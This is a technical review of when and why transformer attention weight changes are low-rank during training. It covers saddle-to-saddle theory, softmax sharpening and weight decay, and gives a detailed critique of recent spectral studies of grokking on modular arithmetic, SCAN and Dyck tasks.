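Head size is a more general limit on rank. If query vectors have 32 numbers and token vectors have 128, three-quarters of the query-key product's singular values are zero before training starts. The right comparison for the product's effective rank is therefore 32, or 64 for its change, not 128.

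Multiplying two matrices also makes the spectrum more uneven, even when the product can reach full rank. Mehendale and Chopra replaced the first layer of their MLP with such a product. Before training, its effective rank was about 93, compared with 115 for an ordinary random matrix. An untrained query-key product should show a similar effect, so a single random matrix is the wrong baseline for it.

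The number of tokens in a batch also limits the rank of each gradient, because the gradient for W_Q or W_K is a sum of outer products with one term per token vector. A batch of four 20-token prompts has at most 80 terms, so the gradient has rank at most 80 even if each token vector has 4,096 numbers. After ten steps of plain gradient descent, the total change has rank at most 800.

Repeated vectors do not raise the limit. Dyck strings have two kinds of parenthesis and 24 positions, so the first attention layer receives at most 48 different vectors at any training step. The gradients of its query and key matrices therefore have rank at most 48 out of 128, however large the batch. These limits hold for gradients and for the updates made by plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. AdamW scales each weight separately, which can raise the rank of its update above these limits.

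### The controls a convincing claim needs

Anyone claiming that a new ability made a weight change low-rank should include these controls:

1. A simulated path that starts from the network's actual initial weights, shrinks them at the actual rate and adds random steps as long as the real gradient steps. The snapshots, centring and statistic should be the same as for the real path.
2. The same analysis with the decay subtracted. For checkpoints s and t, this means replacing W_t − W_s with W_t − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ⁻ˢ W_s. If the learning rate is constant, only the contribution of the gradient steps remains.
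3. Networks with the same architecture, optimiser and weight decay that never acquire the ability. Unlucky random seeds are the closest match but may be scarce, as only one of Mehendale and Chopra's 30 transformers with a weight decay of 1.0 failed to grok. Random labels are an alternative. The effective rank of their MLP's first layer fell by about 1% with random labels and 10% with real ones.
4. An untrained network of the same shape, along with the highest rank that the head size, the input vectors and the positions used for prediction allow.
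5. Weight changes over equally long stretches before and after the onset. If these are just as concentrated, the concentration is a general feature of the training run and does not mark the arrival of the ability.

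## Why might attention weights change in only a few directions at a time?

Gradient descent can itself limit a weight change to a few directions. When the weights start tiny, it strengthens some directions much faster than others, and the fastest can finish growing before the next one becomes noticeable. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified transformer in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023).

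### Growth from near zero

In the simplified transformer, all four matrices of every attention head are diagonal, meaning every entry off the main diagonal is zero. The query-key product is therefore also diagonal, and each diagonal entry is one query weight u times one key weight v. Training changes only the attention weights and follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

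Let g be the rate at which the loss would fall if the product uv rose. The chain rule gives

du/dt = g·v and dv/dt = g·u.

The difference u² − v² never changes, because its rate of change is 2guv − 2guv = 0. Boix-Adserà and colleagues call this a conservation law. If both weights start out tiny, neither can become large without the other. The sum u + v grows at a rate of g times its own size. While all the weights are tiny, g hardly changes, so this growth is exponential.

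Suppose the query and key weights for two directions all start at 0.0001, with g = 1 for the first direction and 0.5 for the second.

| Time | First direction: weights | First direction: product | Second direction: weights | Second direction: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 6.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
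| 9.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The first pair of weights reaches 1 at time 9.2, when the second pair is still at 0.01. For the first three-quarters of that time, the leading entry of the query-key product stays below 0.01, so the loss barely moves. In the last quarter, the entry rises to 1 and the loss drops suddenly. The change in the product is almost exactly rank one, because its two entries are 1 and 0.0001. The first direction stops growing once it has corrected its part of the error, and the loss stays on a new plateau until the second pair also reaches about 1, which would happen at time 18.4 if its g remained 0.5.

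The network spends each plateau near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in at least one direction. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, for a very small starting size α, each plateau lasts for a time proportional to log(1/α), while the length of each jump does not depend on α. Each jump raises the rank of one product (query-key or value-output) in one head of one layer by at most one.

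The proof assumes that no two directions become large at the same moment, but directions with similar growth rates come close to doing so. If weights start at size α and one direction grows r times as fast as the fastest, its weights have reached α^(1−r) when the fastest direction's weights reach 1. With α = 0.0001, that is 0.01 for r = 0.5 but 0.4 for r = 0.9. For r = 0.9, α would have to be 10⁻²⁰ to bring this down to 0.01.

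The proof also assumes that each plateau is a stable resting point for the weights that have already grown, and that small disturbances don't change where a jump ends. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these assumptions by training one diagonal head to imitate another on 1,000 random sequences. Stages were visible at a starting scale of 0.01 and became sharper as they reduced the scale to 10⁻³². When they disturbed the weights during a plateau, the weights soon returned to their earlier course.

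However, the assumption of diagonal weights builds in part of the conclusion, because the rank of a diagonal matrix is its number of nonzero entries and the coordinate axes fix every possible direction in advance. The theorem therefore explains why the weights grow in one direction at a time, but not what determines those directions. In two-layer linear networks, the data determine them. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves that full weight matrices in these networks first grow along the strongest correlation between inputs and targets, with the same α^(1−r) separation from the next strongest.

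The theorem also limits how much the rank of the *weights* grows in one jump, not the rank of the weight *change*. All the directions a head has already learned can readjust during a later jump, so although the first jump is a rank-one change, the tenth could have a ΔW of rank ten.

### How softmax makes steady growth look sudden

Softmax can turn a steady change in the weights into an abrupt change in attention. Suppose a head gives 100 tokens equal scores, and training gradually raises the correct token's score by b. That token's share of the attention is then eᵇ/(eᵇ + 99).

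| Score bonus | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4.6 | 50% |
| 7 | 92% |

Raising the bonus from 0 to 3 adds 16 percentage points to the right token's share of attention, and raising it from 3 to 7 adds 75. Going from 10% to 90% takes an increase of 4.4 in the bonus however many tokens there are, but with more tokens the rise starts at a higher bonus. With 10,000 tokens, a bonus of 7 would give the right token only about 10% of the attention.

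A head's weights may therefore have changed quite steadily even if its attention switched from uniform to focused between two checkpoints, as it did in Baherwani and colleagues' parity task.

The bonus does not always keep growing. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) finds that the share of attention on an input's distinctive tokens can settle at a level such as 40%. Whether it settles early or keeps rising depends on how fast the query-key weights learn relative to the value and output weights. The paper isolates the effect of the value and output weights by freezing the share, training only those weights, and measuring how much the loss would change if the share rose by 0.005.

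### Tests on vision and language transformers

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, with full matrices, default initial weights and all layers learning. They used Adam, which is AdamW without weight decay. They trained vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, to classify images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and they trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. For each head, they subtracted the initial query-key product from the later one and computed the stable rank of the difference.

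The stable rank rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the initial product. It rose similarly in vision transformers trained with plain stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, starting from smaller weights lowered the final stable rank and made the step-by-step growth easier to see, as the theory predicts. With default initial weights, the growth was harder to see on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet because the rank did not rise as much.

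These models were trained without weight decay, so the shrinking of the initial weights cannot explain the result. But a long tail of weak directions has little effect on stable rank, and the experiments include no networks trained on random labels, which could show whether the low rank depends on learning something general. The published curves also rise smoothly rather than in steps, though each curve averages over all the heads in a layer, which could hide jumps in individual heads. The team did not determine when any ability appeared, so the results don't connect a rank-one change to the onset of an ability.

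### When a whole head arrives at once

Removing the softmax from attention gives linear attention, whose training is much easier to analyse, even with full matrices. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies it on a regression task. Each sequence contains pairs (x, y), where y = w·x for a hidden vector w that changes from one sequence to the next. The model must predict y for a final x.

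In the simplest version, each head's query and key vectors have only one entry, so the product of its query and key weights has rank one. The model had four heads, and its inputs had variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along four perpendicular directions. The loss fell in four drops. In each drop, one head's query and key weights aligned with the highest-variance direction not yet learned, while the other heads hardly changed. Even in a late drop, the weight change is nearly rank one, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee. The time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so the lowest-variance direction takes about 16 times as long as the highest-variance one.

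One head comes to dominate each direction because heads grow faster than exponentially. A head's effect is the product of its value, key and query weights, so when all three have size s, each grows at a rate proportional to s². Suppose two heads start at 0.02 and 0.01 along the same direction, with ds/dt = s². The first shoots up around time 50, when the second has only reached 0.02. With exponential growth, the second would stay half the size of the first. Zhang, Saxe and Latham conclude more generally that the data separate the growth of different directions in linear networks, whereas the random starting sizes separate the growth of different heads in linear attention. They therefore measure a model's complexity by the number of active heads, not the rank of the weights.

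An attention head that can represent several directions may learn them almost together. Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained models on eight-dimensional inputs and varied the dimension of the query vectors. The loss had eight plateaus with one-dimensional queries, but only two conspicuous ones with four-dimensional queries. Once a head's value weight has grown, it increases the gradients for all of that head's query and key weights, so the remaining directions follow with little or no delay. A head's query-key product could therefore change by a matrix of rank four during a single abrupt drop in the loss. The heads in Boix-Adserà and colleagues' CIFAR transformers had 128-dimensional queries, which would allow changes of much higher rank.

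An abrupt drop in loss doesn't require a low-rank weight change. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained the query-key product directly as a single matrix, the loss fell in one drop. If the inputs have the same variance in every direction and the starting weights are tiny, this matrix grows as a multiple of the identity, which has full rank. Training separate query and key matrices leads to the same final solution through several drops. So the number of directions that change together depends partly on how the model stores its weights, not only on the task.

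Softmax attention produced the same contrast in their simulations, with one drop for the merged matrix and several for separate ones. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) analyses several softmax heads on a similar regression task. It reduces their training to how the weights' spectra evolve and finds three phases, which it calls warm-up, emergence and convergence.

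### Where the direction can come from

Some starting weights keep training diagonal without an explicit constraint. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) starts the query and key matrices of linear attention as small multiples of the identity, and training then only rescales them along the principal directions of the data. Random starting matrices do not have this form.

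Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, derive the direction for softmax attention that trains together with the embedding and output matrices. Their transformer has one layer and one head, and learns from random sequences. With a fixed probability, the next token repeats the current one. Otherwise, it is a random draw in which one token is much more common than the rest. All weights start out tiny and follow gradient flow, and training goes through a cycle of four stages:

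1. **Condensation.** The embedding and output matrices grow and become nearly rank one. All the token vectors then lie along a single direction, a. The query and key weights stay tiny, because changing the attention pattern has almost no effect while the other matrices are near zero.
2. **Focus.** The network reaches a saddle point, and the query and key weights begin to grow along a. All tokens attend more to the most common token.
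3. **Dilution.** The embeddings readjust, and the rarer tokens attend less to the common one. The query and key matrices remain rank one.
4. **A new direction.** Small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens make another embedding direction unstable, and the cycle begins again.

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) had already derived the late start and the fall in rank of the query and key weights. The newer paper gives the direction explicitly. Let q and k be the parts of the query and key weights that act on direction a. Near the saddle point in stage 2,

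dq/dt = c·k and dk/dt = c·q,

where c is a positive constant. These equations have the same form as those of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, but without diagonal weights. The other parts of the query and key weights don't grow.

One possible reason is that the inputs to the attention layer span only a few directions. If the token vectors all lie on one line, the gradients of the query and key matrices have rank one regardless of what the head is learning. A rank-one update could therefore result from a poor embedding rather than a simple ability. Comparing the rank of the update with the rank of the head's input vectors at the same step would help distinguish the two causes.

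The first update also doesn't complete the skill. The next token depends only on the current one, so an ideal head would attend to the current token, but stage 2 produces a general preference for the most common token. In a test with four tokens that had frequencies of 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%, every token's attention to the most common one rose between steps 350 and 550. Afterwards, the most common token attended mainly to itself, while the others attended to it less. The attention pattern kept changing substantially in stage 3, although the query and key weights gained no new direction.

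Chen, Lin and colleagues saw similar swings towards and away from frequent tokens when they trained the same small architecture on Wikipedia text and on simple children's stories. These results cover attention patterns and the sizes of token vectors but not the rank of the query-key updates, so they support the proposed order of events more than the rank-one claim.

### Weight decay and a low-rank end point

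Even if many directions change at once, weight decay can leave the final query-key product with low rank. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) calculated this effect in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* for one softmax head that uses the same matrix for queries and keys. The input tokens are random vectors, and a hidden query-key product generates the correct answers. The calculation becomes exact as the dimension of the token vectors grows, provided the number of training examples grows with the square of that dimension.

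Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the sum of the singular values of the product WWᵀ. This penalty subtracts the same amount from every singular value and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. Ignoring noise and an overall rescaling, if the hidden product has singular values of 5, 2 and 1 and the penalty subtracts 1.5, the head learns 3.5, 0.5 and 0, so the weakest direction disappears. If the penalty subtracts only 0.5, the head learns 4.5, 1.5 and 0.5 and keeps all three directions. Penalising the sum of the squared entries of the product itself would not set small singular values to zero.

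More training data or weaker weight decay lowers the cutoff, so weaker directions enter, strongest first. In heads trained with Adam on token vectors of length 100 to 400, the errors and spectra closely matched the predictions. The bias towards low rank also helped when the hidden product had a rank only 5% of the maximum. In that case, training W gave lower test error than training the product directly, at every amount of data tested.

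Boncoraglio and colleagues call this sequential recovery, but the sequence occurs as the amount of training data increases, not as training proceeds. Their theory describes the minimum of the loss, where training ends, and does not cover which directions change first during training. It predicts that the final weights are low-rank, not that their change from the random starting weights is low-rank.

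### How far the theories reach

Plateaus and clean separation between directions both depend on small starting weights. If the weights in the worked example started at 0.1, the first direction would reach 1 after 2.3 units of time, when the second would already be at 0.32. In Zhang, Singh and colleagues' simulations, larger starting weights shortened every plateau, and at the largest scale the loss fell smoothly from the start. Intermediate scales produced a mixture of plateaus and smooth decline, which they consider closer to practice.

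The preference for one direction can also be weak in other architectures. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep networks without attention leave the saddle point at zero. It proves that, along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which guarantees a factor of only 2 at layer 16.

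The exponential growth in the worked example depends on plain gradient steps. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, so halving g leaves the step almost unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.001 and steady gradients, both pairs of weights would grow by about 0.001 per step and reach 1 together after roughly 1,000 steps. This is an inference from the update rule, and it applies most directly to diagonal matrices, where each direction has its own weights. In a full matrix, AdamW rescales individual entries rather than directions, so a gradient already concentrated in a few directions can still give a concentrated update. The low stable ranks that Boix-Adserà and colleagues measured with Adam may therefore come from concentrated gradients rather than from directions growing exponentially at different rates.

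Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theorem allows any number of heads and layers, but it assumes that no two directions arrive together, which is less plausible in a large model that is learning thousands of skills. If an ability needs several heads, as induction does, those heads would grow in separate stages under the theorem. The rank-one change at the onset would then be only the last of the changes the ability needs, and adding it to a much earlier checkpoint might do nothing. Zhang, Singh and colleagues study several heads in a single layer, while Boncoraglio and colleagues and *Focus and Dilution* study a single head.

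Saddle-to-saddle theories describe abrupt learning in which a high training loss drives the growth of each new direction, but before grokking the training loss is already near zero. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also note that their theory excludes losses such as cross-entropy, because the weights can keep growing without reaching a resting point. They suggest that regularisation, such as weight decay, might fix this.

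Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, address the delay directly, for a transformer with one layer and one head followed by an MLP. Their tasks depend on a few positions in the input. If the head gives one of those positions too little attention, two inputs that differ only there look almost the same to the MLP, which then cannot generalise. The MLP can still memorise the training examples, and once it has, the attention scores receive very little gradient. The gradient for each score is at most

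2·L·‖W_V‖·√(2 × loss),

where L is the steepest rate at which the MLP's output can change and ‖W_V‖ is the size of the value matrix. If the loss falls by a factor of 10,000 and the other terms stay the same, this limit falls by a factor of 100. Weight decay must then shrink the MLP until it can no longer hold the memorised answers, which raises the loss and lets attention learn again.

The predicted delay is inversely proportional to weight decay. Verma's grokking times are roughly consistent with this, since increasing weight decay by a factor of 20 shortened them by a factor of 13. Hidajat and colleagues could also speed up or prevent grokking by adding a loss term that pulls attention towards the correct positions. This is evidence that the attention pattern can control the onset of grokking, but it does not show that the weight change behind the pattern has low rank. The limit on the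 gradient doesn't directly limit AdamW's steps, because AdamW rescales small gradients.

Weight decay might also recreate the small starting weights that saddle-to-saddle theories assume. Decay would have almost erased any weight with no gradient by step 6,500, when the first of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers grokked. A useful direction could then grow from near zero long after memorisation and produce a nearly rank-one change. None of these papers proves that this happens in a transformer trained with AdamW.

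## How concentrated are attention updates when small transformers suddenly generalise?

In February 2026, Yongzhong Xu published two studies of attention weights during grokking, one on modular arithmetic and the other on SCAN and Dyck. On all three tasks, the attention weights moved largely along one direction. Weight decay could account for much of that movement, and neither study clearly separates its effect from the arrival of the ability.

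### Tasks, models and thresholds

Xu trained transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. The networks generalised on a + b, a − b, a × b and a² + b², but never on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab, in up to 200,000 training steps. Xu ran each operation with three random seeds at a weight decay of 1.0 and three without weight decay, 36 runs in all. For the weight measurements on SCAN and Dyck, Xu also used three seeds with decay and three without.

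| | Modular arithmetic | Dyck | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 290,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| Layers | 2 | 2 | 3 encoder, 3 decoder |
| Training examples | 4,704 | 50 | 2,048 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Main onset threshold | 90% test accuracy | 98% in three consecutive tests | 98% in three consecutive tests |
| Onset by that threshold | 1,900–3,400 | 2,900–7,500 | 6,500–7,200 |
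| Onset at 95% accuracy | not given | 600–1,400 | 2,500–4,000 |

The arithmetic onsets are averages for each operation. The SCAN and Dyck study uses the 98% threshold for most of its results and the 95% threshold for its analysis of singular values. Switching thresholds moves the average Dyck onset from step 1,000 to about step 4,900, enough to change which events came first.

### How much of the path lies along one direction

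In the arithmetic runs that generalised, the first-component share of the attention matrices was 68–83%, against about 61% for a random walk. Xu reports that these shares were 5–20 standard deviations above the average of the simulated walks. The same paper later gives shares of 70–94% for what seems to be the same measurement.

Those z-scores make the difference look larger than it is. If the simulations averaged about 61%, z-scores of 5–20 imply that the simulated walks varied by only about one percentage point, so even a weak drift produces a high z-score.

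On SCAN and Dyck, the first component held 70–85% of the variance for attention matrices and 40–60% for MLP matrices. Xu reports z-scores above 3, but these can hardly include the MLP matrices if their shares were below a random walk's. When Xu trained transformers on three arithmetic tasks at once, the first component held 90–97% of the variance. That analysis did not centre the path, so the comparable figure for a random walk is 81%.

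Xu takes the gap between attention and MLP matrices as a sign that attention is mainly responsible for the transition. The Dyck networks suggest another explanation. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* reports that all four first-layer heads ended up attending almost uniformly to earlier positions. Uniform attention averages the tokens so far, which gives the fraction of open parentheses and hence the depth. A head attends uniformly when all its scores are equal, and erasing its query and key weights is an easy way to make them equal. The query and key matrices may have moved in nearly a straight line because weight decay was erasing weights that the solution did not need.

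Attention weights do not always follow such a concentrated path. In an earlier study, Xu trained transformers with plain gradient descent to add marked numbers in a sequence. In models with only attention layers, three or four components explained 90% of the variance in each matrix's path, compared with six for a random walk. Models that also had MLP layers showed no clear concentration. The two February studies of grokking also used models with MLP layers, but trained them with AdamW and strong weight decay.

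### The operations that never generalised

The two failed arithmetic operations are the best available control for weight decay, but Xu's paper is inconsistent about whether the 68–83% range includes them. According to a figure caption, all operations exceeded the random-walk baseline by more than five standard deviations. If that includes the two failures, neither the share nor its z-score can distinguish networks that will generalise from those that won't.

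These controls aren't perfect. Test accuracy on the two operations never exceeded 78%, but guessing would give about 1%, so some of the networks may have partly generalised. Training also stopped soon after a successful network generalised, while an unsuccessful one could continue for 200,000 steps, so a fair comparison would use training paths of equal length.

Most of Xu's other comparisons are between runs with and without weight decay. The SCAN and Dyck paper says that its shares of 15–30% without decay match the arithmetic result, but the arithmetic shares were described as "moderately high". A share of 15–30% is far below that of a random walk, so successive steps must have partly undone one another. This could happen if the weights jittered around a fixed point after memorisation. The Dyck paths cover 20,000 steps, which is long enough for such jitter to dominate.

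### Why the path and the update window disagree

The update window gives the opposite ranking. For the four successful arithmetic operations, Xu took ten consecutive updates, each covering 100 training steps, and measured the gap ratio, which is the ratio between the singular values on either side of the chosen gap. Before the onset, it averaged 1.40 in runs with weight decay and 2.83 in runs without, so the runs that only memorised had the more concentrated updates. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) gives 2.58 instead of 2.83 for the same comparison.

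A high first-component share and a low gap ratio can occur together. Suppose every update consists of a steady drift plus a random part just over three times as long. In a window of ten updates, the first singular value is only about 1.4 times the second, because the random parts obscure most of the drift. Over many updates, however, the total drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total random part grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. After 30 snapshots, the first-component share would be about 84%. This simple model roughly matches what Xu found in the runs that generalised.

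By the same calculation, a gap ratio of 2.83 requires a drift nearly as long as the random part. If that drift had kept its direction for 30 snapshots, the share would have been about 97%. Without weight decay, the shares were much lower than that on SCAN and Dyck, and only "moderately high" in arithmetic. Updates in the memorising runs therefore probably pointed in similar directions only for a while.

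Xu's explanation is that memorisation produces strongly aligned gradients, while a network building a general solution spreads its updates over more directions. But the measurements come from before the onset, when the runs with decay had also memorised their training data. Weight decay itself could have lowered the ratio, whether or not the network was about to generalise. Measuring the two failed operations would help settle this, but the published comparison omits them.

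The main source of movement along the window's leading direction also changes at the onset, from the gradient to weight decay. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* measures this by splitting each AdamW update on Dyck and SCAN into a gradient part and a weight-decay part. Before the onset, the gradient supplied 98% of the movement along that direction on Dyck and 89% on SCAN, measured by squared length. At the onset, it supplied 5% and 0.2%, and weight decay supplied the rest.

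The paper describes this as a lasting switch from learning to compression. Late in training, the gradient's contribution was 2% on SCAN but had returned to 87% on Dyck. The paper also reports that the switch occurred in every run that generalised and in none of the controls, but the controls could not have shown it because they had no weight decay.

### The leading singular values tie, then separate

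In the arithmetic study, Xu also tracked the singular values of the query matrix itself. In one addition run, events occurred in this order.

1. At step 1,400, the gap between the second and third singular values shrank.
2. At step 1,700, the first and second were almost equal.
3. At step 2,700, the difference between W_Q W_K and W_K W_Q reached its peak.
4. At step 2,800, the first singular value had pulled away from the second.
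5. At step 3,100, test accuracy reached 90%.

Xu reports the same order in all 12 runs that generalised. The first two singular values came within 0.002–0.02 of each other, and the gap then grew by a factor of 15–25. Xu argues that when two singular values are equal, their directions can rotate freely, which makes the network unstable until one value becomes larger than the other.

A near-tie can arise more simply when a growing direction overtakes a shrinking one, because their strengths must be almost equal at some point, whatever either direction does. Large random matrices, such as the Dyck query matrix before training, also have nearly tied singular values. The near-tie isn't clearly present in every arithmetic model either. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu studied a one-layer transformer in which the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second rose from about 1.6 to 2.0 by the onset,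 whereas a near-tie would bring it close to 1.

The peak in step 3 is hard to interpret because a head's attention scores depend on W_QᵀW_K, not on either of the products Xu compares. The peak also came at training step 600 for all three Dyck seeds and 1,500 for all three SCAN seeds, although their onsets of generalisation varied by hundreds of steps or more, so it cannot be used to predict which seed will generalise first.

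On SCAN and Dyck, the first singular value separated from the second after the onset of generalisation. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* reports that the first singular value of the query matrix was only 1.02–1.19 times the second when test accuracy reached 95%. By the end of training, the ratio was 6–12 on SCAN and about 1,800–3,200 on Dyck. Xu therefore revised the earlier account for these two tasks, where the separation now appears to result from weight decay acting on a network that has already generalised.

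### When the first-component share falls

Xu also recalculated the first-component share during training, each time using all the snapshots up to that step. On Dyck, the share for one seed peaked at about 87% at step 600 and then fell to 52%. Xu counts this as a lead of 2,300 steps, because that seed met the 98% threshold at step 2,900. But the seed had 95% accuracy by step 600, so a 95% threshold would give no lead. On SCAN, the share was still rising after the onset.

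The two papers contradict each other on arithmetic. The first states that concentration increases as grokking progresses, while the second states that the share falls before generalisation, as it does on Dyck.

Differences in the speed of weight decay could explain most of these orderings, though this is an inference from the training settings that Xu does not test. Decay shrank each weight by 0.1% per step for arithmetic and Dyck but by 0.01% for SCAN. The table gives the share of an unused initial weight that would remain at the onset.

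| Task and threshold | Initial weight remaining at onset | Singular values separate | First-component share falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 90% | 3–15% | before onset | papers disagree |
| Dyck, 98% | less than 6% | not reported | before onset |
| Dyck, 95% | 25–55% | after onset | at onset (one seed) |
| SCAN, 98% | 49–52% | not reported | after onset |
| SCAN, 95% | 67–78% | after onset | after onset |

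The spectrum changed before the onset in runs where weight decay had almost erased the initial weights, and later in runs where much of them remained. This is expected if the changes followed weight decay rather than the ability. Shrinking the initial weights keeps the first-component share high, and one singular direction can stand out only after the random directions around it have faded.

The match isn't exact. At about step 6,000, slightly before the 98% onset, decay on SCAN reached the level at which the Dyck share peaked, yet the SCAN share kept rising. The two setups also differ in architecture and data. Training SCAN and Dyck at the same learning rate, or subtracting the decay from both paths, would be a better test.

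### A rival signal from the order of two gradient steps

Xu's preferred warning signal, the commutator defect, measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. It does not measure rank. To compute it, Xu takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting weights, and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the two step lengths. It is zero if a step on either batch leaves the other batch's gradient unchanged, so it reflects the curvature of the loss.

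The signal also depends on the size of the gradients. For small steps, the distance between the end points is proportional to the curvature times one gradient, while the denominator contains two gradients. The signal can therefore rise because the curvature has grown or because the gradients have shrunk faster than the curvature. The second can happen once a network has memorised its training data.

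Xu treats the signal as a warning when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 arithmetic runs that generalised, this happened 600–1,600 steps before the onset of generalisation (mean 1,117). The signal also rose to 30–50 times its early value on the two operations that never generalised, well above the tenfold criterion. It eventually reached at least 500 times its early value in the successful runs, but this difference became clear only in hindsight. Xu acknowledges that the signal detects a change in the loss surface but does not show whether generalisation will follow.

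The alarm also poorly predicts when a run will generalise. In all three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001, it came at step 200, while onset, as defined by the 98% threshold, ranged from step 2,900 to step 7,500. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the alarm came at step 1,000 in one Dyck run, which generalised at step 44,000, and at step 13,500 in another, which generalised at step 29,000. One SCAN run generalised without a detectable alarm. In the earlier study of marked numbers, the signal kept growing long after the training loss had levelled off and accuracy had reached 100%.

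Xu emphasises that the lead time grows faster than the onset time as training slows down. For SCAN, the fitted formula is

lead = 0.149 × onset^1.18.

This cannot serve as a forecast as it stands, because it needs the onset as an input. It also fails for the slowest SCAN run, which generalised at step 115,000. It gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training began, but the actual alarm came at step 3,000. Leads of 95% or more of the training time mostly show that the alarm goes off early, which is easy to achieve when the onset is very late.

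### Does any of these forecast an onset?

Xu summarises this work as showing that spectral geometry predicts generalisation 600–1,700 steps ahead on all three task families. In the arithmetic study, the lead of 600–1,600 steps comes from the order-of-steps signal. The main spectral candidate is the gap between the squares of the second and third singular values of the update window. In arithmetic, this gap fell before all 12 onsets of generalisation, by a factor of 40 on average. It fell in only one of the 12 runs without weight decay, and that run also generalised, at step 41,700.

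The gap depends on the size of the updates as well as their directions. If every update became 6.3 times shorter and kept its direction, the gap would shrink by a factor of 40. The part of each update that comes from weight decay gets shorter as the weights shrink. A table in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* also states that the comparison omits the two operations that failed to generalise with weight decay. On SCAN and Dyck, the gap also fell without weight decay, though more gradually.

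Results from a different network give further reason for doubt. Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, tested an update-window detector on modular addition in a two-layer network without attention. The detector fires when the gap after the second direction rises rapidly. With windows of 20 updates, it fired in all 15 runs that generalised and in none of the 15 runs without weight decay. But it typically fired 35 epochs (passes through the training data) after test accuracy had reached 99%. With windows of five or ten updates, it also fired in all three runs tested without weight decay. When the network used ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, the detector fired in none of the 15 runs that generalised.

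No convincing test has shown that any of these measurements can predict the onset of generalisation. Such a test would fix the alarm rule in advance, apply it to runs that have the same weight decay, only some of which generalise, and count false alarms as well as successes. Comparing runs with and without weight decay is too easy a test, because weight decay alone predicts most of the outcomes. In Verma's transformers, almost no runs generalised when the weight decay coefficient was well below about 0.016, and nearly all did once it reached 0.1.

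The training settings can also predict when generalisation begins, without measuring the weights. For addition, Xu's networks generalised at about step 2,900 with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.00005, a weight decay of 0.1 and one more layer, they generalised at about step 570,000. Weight decay was 200 times slower in the second setting, and the onset came 197 times later. In both cases, decay alone would have removed about 94% of an unused weight by the onset. A warning signal should do better than this rule, which would also predict an onset for a³ + ab, where none came.

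## Do the leading update directions carry the new ability?

Xu examined this question in three papers from April 2026. In a network that had already learned its task, moving the weights along the leading directions of the update window changed the network's internal vectors, sometimes in patterns that matched the task. But when Xu removed those directions from training, the network acquired the ability just as early.

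### What a small push along a leading direction changes

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) took the three leading directions of 20 consecutive updates to a two-layer transformer's 131,072 attention weights. The transformer learned arithmetic modulo 97, as in the earlier studies.

Xu first tried to match these directions to parts of the network. If a direction belonged to one attention head, most of its squared length would lie in that head's weights. The largest share was only about 14%, which Xu compares with the 12.5% that an even spread over eight heads would give. However, Xu defines the share for a single matrix within a head, and there are 32 such matrices. An even spread over them would give about 3%, so the directions may be less diffuse than Xu concludes.

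The directions did not correspond to single features either. A small push along a leading direction changed the network's final vectors in many ways at once, with an effective rank of about 40 out of 128 (computed from squared singular values). Xu also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each vector as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. Pairs of leading directions overlapped by 0.25–0.60 in the 20 features they changed most. Pairs of random directions overlapped by 0.30–0.83 on average, depending on the operation, and the leading directions never overlapped more than the random ones.

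Xu found a pattern in how strongly different inputs respond to changes along the leading directions. Xu shifted the attention weights by 0.5% of their length along a leading direction and measured how far the final vector moved for every pair (a, b). Averaging the squared movement over all pairs with the same answer gives 97 numbers, which a Fourier transform splits into waves of 48 frequencies. For addition, the strongest waves of the three leading directions had frequencies 26, 26 and 25, and held 33%, 16% and 40% of the power.

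For multiplication, no wave accounted for more than 11% until Xu replaced each number with its discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication modulo 97 into addition modulo 96. All three directions then peaked at frequency 29, and the first direction's strongest wave rose from 5% to 32%.

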